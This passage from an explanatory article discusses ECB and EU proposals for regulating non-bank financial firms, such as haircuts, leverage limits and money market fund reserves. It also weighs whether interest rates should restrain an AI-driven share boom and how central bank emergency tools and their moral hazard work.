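Vujčić also wants money market funds' reserves to be "more usable in times of stress". Under the EU's 2017 rules, some of these funds must keep 30% of their assets in a form they can turn into cash within a week. If heavy withdrawals push a fund below that level, its board has to consider charging investors or blocking withdrawals. This gives investors a reason to leave as the fund approaches 30%, and it gives the manager a reason to sell other assets instead of using the reserve. A larger reserve would not help much if managers were still afraid to use it.

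Minimum haircuts limit leverage directly. With a 2% haircut, a fund can hold bonds worth up to 50 times its own money. A 5% haircut lowers the maximum to 20 times, below the roughly 25 times that the ECB found in hedge funds' basis trades. A minimum haircut also applies to any fund that borrows from a European bank, including one based in the Cayman Islands that no European authority supervises. Such a fund could still borrow from a bank in New York, so European authorities would prefer to act with the United States and Britain.

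Regulators call a haircut rule activity-based because it covers a type of transaction, whoever carries it out. A leverage limit for hedge funds is entity-based, so a firm might avoid it by calling itself something else. Eurofi's *Enhancing the NBFI resilience* (2025) argues for using both approaches. The ESRB has applied the idea to asset management, to lending and to clearing, in which a central firm stands between buyers and sellers. It sees a case for encouraging central clearing of government bond trades and repo, which would make it harder for banks to lend without a haircut.

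Since 2024, Ireland has required its LDI funds that serve British pension schemes to be able to withstand a three-percentage-point rise in British yields. By the duration rule, such a rise would cut the value of bonds with a duration of 20 by about 60%, so a fund with £100 of its own money can hold about £167 of them, compared with £300 in the earlier example of the 2022 crisis. The true limit is somewhat higher, because duration overstates large losses. Luxembourg introduced the same requirement at the same time, so funds could not avoid it by moving there.

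Supervisors also lack information. On 2 December, Vujčić asked for more data sharing and coordination across borders. Finadium's *ECB's Montagner on NBFI risk and regulatory thinking* reports that the ECB and national central banks call for stress tests that cover banks and non-banks together. The Bank of England ran such a test with about 50 firms and published the results in 2024. Some funds expected that, in a crisis, they could borrow through repo from banks that did not intend to lend to them. A test of banks or funds alone would have missed this.

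Data sharing is probably the best of these proposals to start with. It costs savers almost nothing, and authorities need the data to decide how strict the other measures should be.

### More market finance, with more safeguards

Vujčić's "key message" on 16 November was that Europe needs more market-based finance, together with stronger safeguards across the system, so he was not trying to shrink the non-bank sector. His speech opened Euro Finance Week, an annual industry conference. EconoTimes' *ECB Vice-President Vujčić Ties Market Finance Push to Stronger Safeguards* (2026) links the speech to the savings and investments union, the EU's plan to direct more of Europeans' savings into companies.

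Banks are poorly suited to financing risky new businesses. If a bank lends €1 million at 6% to each of ten start-ups and seven fail, it may lose €7 million and earn only €180,000 a year in interest from the others. A shareholder who invests the same amounts also loses €7 million, but makes a profit overall if just one of the survivors grows to 20 times its original value. Many European policymakers think a shortage of such shareholders helps to explain why Europe trails the United States and China in new technology.

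The European Commission is already encouraging more of this investment. The EU's financial services commissioner described changes that make it easier for pension funds to buy shares and invest in start-ups (Albuquerque, 2026). Insurers and banks can get more favourable treatment under the capital rules when they invest alongside public programmes. These changes could reduce Europe's dependence on American AI shares if the money goes to European companies instead of another world index fund. But a start-up's shares are far harder to sell than Nvidia's, so a fund that buys them and still promises daily withdrawals would be more fragile. Pension funds are better suited to holding such shares because their members cannot withdraw their money in a panic.

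Lagarde has also argued that banks and non-banks should compete under more even rules. She wants to tighten the rules for non-banks rather than lower standards for banks, according to Reuters' *Europe needs tighter regulation of shadow banks, Lagarde says* (2025). By then, non-banks' total assets had reached about 350% of yearly output.

### Where EU law stands

The EU has adopted some of the protections Vujčić wants. A 2024 directive requires managers of most open-ended funds to choose at least two tools for handling heavy withdrawals, such as exit charges or longer notice periods. It also limits borrowing by funds that make loans. Their leverage, as the directive measures it, cannot exceed 175% of the fund's value if investors can withdraw their money, or 300% if they cannot. Countries had to write these rules into national law by April 2026. National authorities could already cap the leverage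 of hedge funds and similar funds based in their own country.

Other parts are missing. Money market funds still operate under the 2017 rules. The Commission consulted in 2024 on whether the EU needed broader macroprudential policies for non-banks, and in December 2026 Vujčić was still urging authorities to carry out internationally agreed reforms "without delay". His predecessor, de Guindos, had devoted a 2023 speech to the subject, *Towards a stronger non-bank financial sector*.

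New EU legislation is unlikely to matter if AI shares fall in the next year or two, so authorities will mostly have to rely on powers they already have. The Commission proposed the fund directive in November 2021, and countries had until April 2026 to apply it, almost four and a half years later. At that pace, a law proposed in early 2027 would take effect in mid-2031.

The fund industry opposes much of this agenda. One complaint is that regulators want to impose bank rules on funds. The ESRB calls this a "myth" and says its approach takes account of the business model of each type of firm. None of the proposals would require an ordinary share fund to hold capital against losses, which supports the ESRB's position.

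The industry has a stronger case on cost. If a bond fund earns 4% on its bonds and 2% on cash, moving an extra 5% of its assets into cash costs investors 0.1% a year, or roughly 3% of their savings over 30 years. Whether this is worth paying depends on how often crises happen and how much the selling hurts people outside the fund. Funds have little reason to consider that harm, which is the main argument for a rule.

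Fund managers also worry about giving authorities the power to stop withdrawals. If investors expect a regulator to use that power in a crisis, they may leave at the first sign of trouble. This is a real danger, similar to the one created by the 30% threshold for money market funds. It is a good reason to prefer measures that apply all the time, such as notice periods, over emergency powers.

### Should central banks raise interest rates to restrain a boom?

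Central banks could also try to restrain share prices with interest rates, but the usual view is that they should not. Kammer (2022) explained in *Remarks at the 6th ESRB Annual Conference* that the first approach is to use interest rates against inflation and macroprudential policy for financial stability.

Modest rate increases have a small effect on share prices. If the return investors demand on a €100 share rises from 8% to 9% for two years and then goes back, the share price falls by about €2. That will not deter someone who expects AI shares to rise by 30% in a year. A rate increase large enough to deter them would also hurt home buyers and companies that have nothing to do with AI.

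Sweden's central bank tried a version of this when it raised its rate from 0.25% in mid-2010 to 2% a year later, partly because it was concerned about household debt. It was then slow to lower the rate. Inflation fell close to zero while unemployment stayed high, and households' debts kept growing relative to their incomes. The bank had cut the rate to zero by the end of 2014.

The main argument on the other side is that regulators cannot reach everyone. Jeremy Stein, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in 2013 that interest rates get "in all of the cracks". A higher rate affects hedge funds, private credit funds and shell companies that own data centres, whatever their legal form or location. Kammer, who led the IMF's European department, doubted that macroprudential policy was strong enough to deal with non-banks. This argument applies more to the AI boom than to Swedish mortgages,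 because Sweden could limit mortgages directly, while nobody in Europe can limit what an American data centre company borrows.

Even so, the case against using interest rates to restrain a boom is stronger for the ECB. Its rate affects dollar borrowing only indirectly, so euro area households and companies would bear most of the cost of trying to restrain one in the United States.

The dispute has little practical effect in late 2026 because inflation is already leading the ECB to raise rates. People who want to restrain the boom and people who care only about inflation can support the same decision. They would disagree if AI shares fell sharply while energy prices were still pushing inflation up. Cutting rates would help borrowers but could let inflation persist. Raising rates to fight inflation can also cause financial trouble. Kammer gave the example of the early 1980s, when the Federal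 Reserve's campaign against inflation contributed to bank failures in the United States and debt crises in Latin America.

### Emergency tools

A central bank can fight inflation and calm a panic at the same time if the panic is brief. In September 2022 the Bank of England was raising rates when it bought government bonds to stop forced selling by liability-driven investment funds. It had sold all the bonds by mid-January 2023 and kept raising rates.

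The ECB's first emergency tool is lending to banks. A bank hands over bonds or loans as collateral and gets cash, so it can pay departing depositors without selling assets at a bad price. Non-banks cannot borrow this way, as Business Recorder's *ECB warns about financial risk coming from shadow banks* notes, so a pension fund that needs cash for a margin call depends on a bank's willingness to pass the money on. In January 2025, the Bank of England opened a facility that lends directly to pension funds, insurers and liability-driven investment (LDI) funds against British government bonds when that market is in trouble.

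The ECB can use a currency swap line to supply banks with dollars, which it cannot print. Euro area banks need dollars to finance their American loans and securities. Through the swap line, the Federal Reserve gives the ECB dollars in exchange for euros, and both agree to reverse the trade later at the same exchange rate. The ECB then lends the dollars to banks. In the spring of 2020, central banks around the world drew about $450 billion this way. The tool would be valuable in a crisis that began with American shares, but it depends on the Federal Reserve's cooperation, and some European officials privately questioned in 2025 whether they could still count on it.

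Bond purchases are the most powerful tool. When everyone wants to sell, a buyer that can create money stops the fall in prices. Sometimes a promise is enough. In July 2012, when Spain was paying more than 7% to borrow for ten years, ECB President Mario Draghi said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Yields fell steeply, and the ECB never bought any bonds under the programme it then set up. In *What resilience takes*, Cipollone credits the statement with removing unwarranted fears.

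Since 2022 the ECB has had another programme, which lets it buy a country's bonds if its yields rise further than its economy and finances justify. The country must have sustainable debt and broadly follow EU budget rules. France would be a difficult case, because its deficit has been above the EU limit for years and part of the rise in its yields reflects its own politics. The ECB would use these tools to try to keep banks lending and bond markets working, not to support AI shares, so shareholders would still take their losses.

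The drawback of such rescues is that investors come to expect them. Suppose a hedge fund's trade earns €2 million in each of 19 years out of 20 and loses €40 million in the other. On average it loses €100,000 a year, so a sensible fund avoids it. If the fund expects a central bank to halve the loss to €20 million, it expects to earn an average of €900,000 a year and has a reason to borrow as much as it can.

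Refusing to help would punish many people who took no such risks, and few central bankers would do it in a real panic. They can make the help less attractive by charging a high interest rate or ending it quickly. In 2022, the Bank of England set a firm end date for its purchases. Three days before it, Governor Andrew Bailey publicly told the funds to finish raising cash. The pound fell on the news, but the purchases ended on schedule and the forced selling did not resume. Central bankers can also limit leverage beforehand. This is the best argument for Vujčić's proposals, because funds that benefit from a rescue should accept some restrictions in normal times, as banks do.
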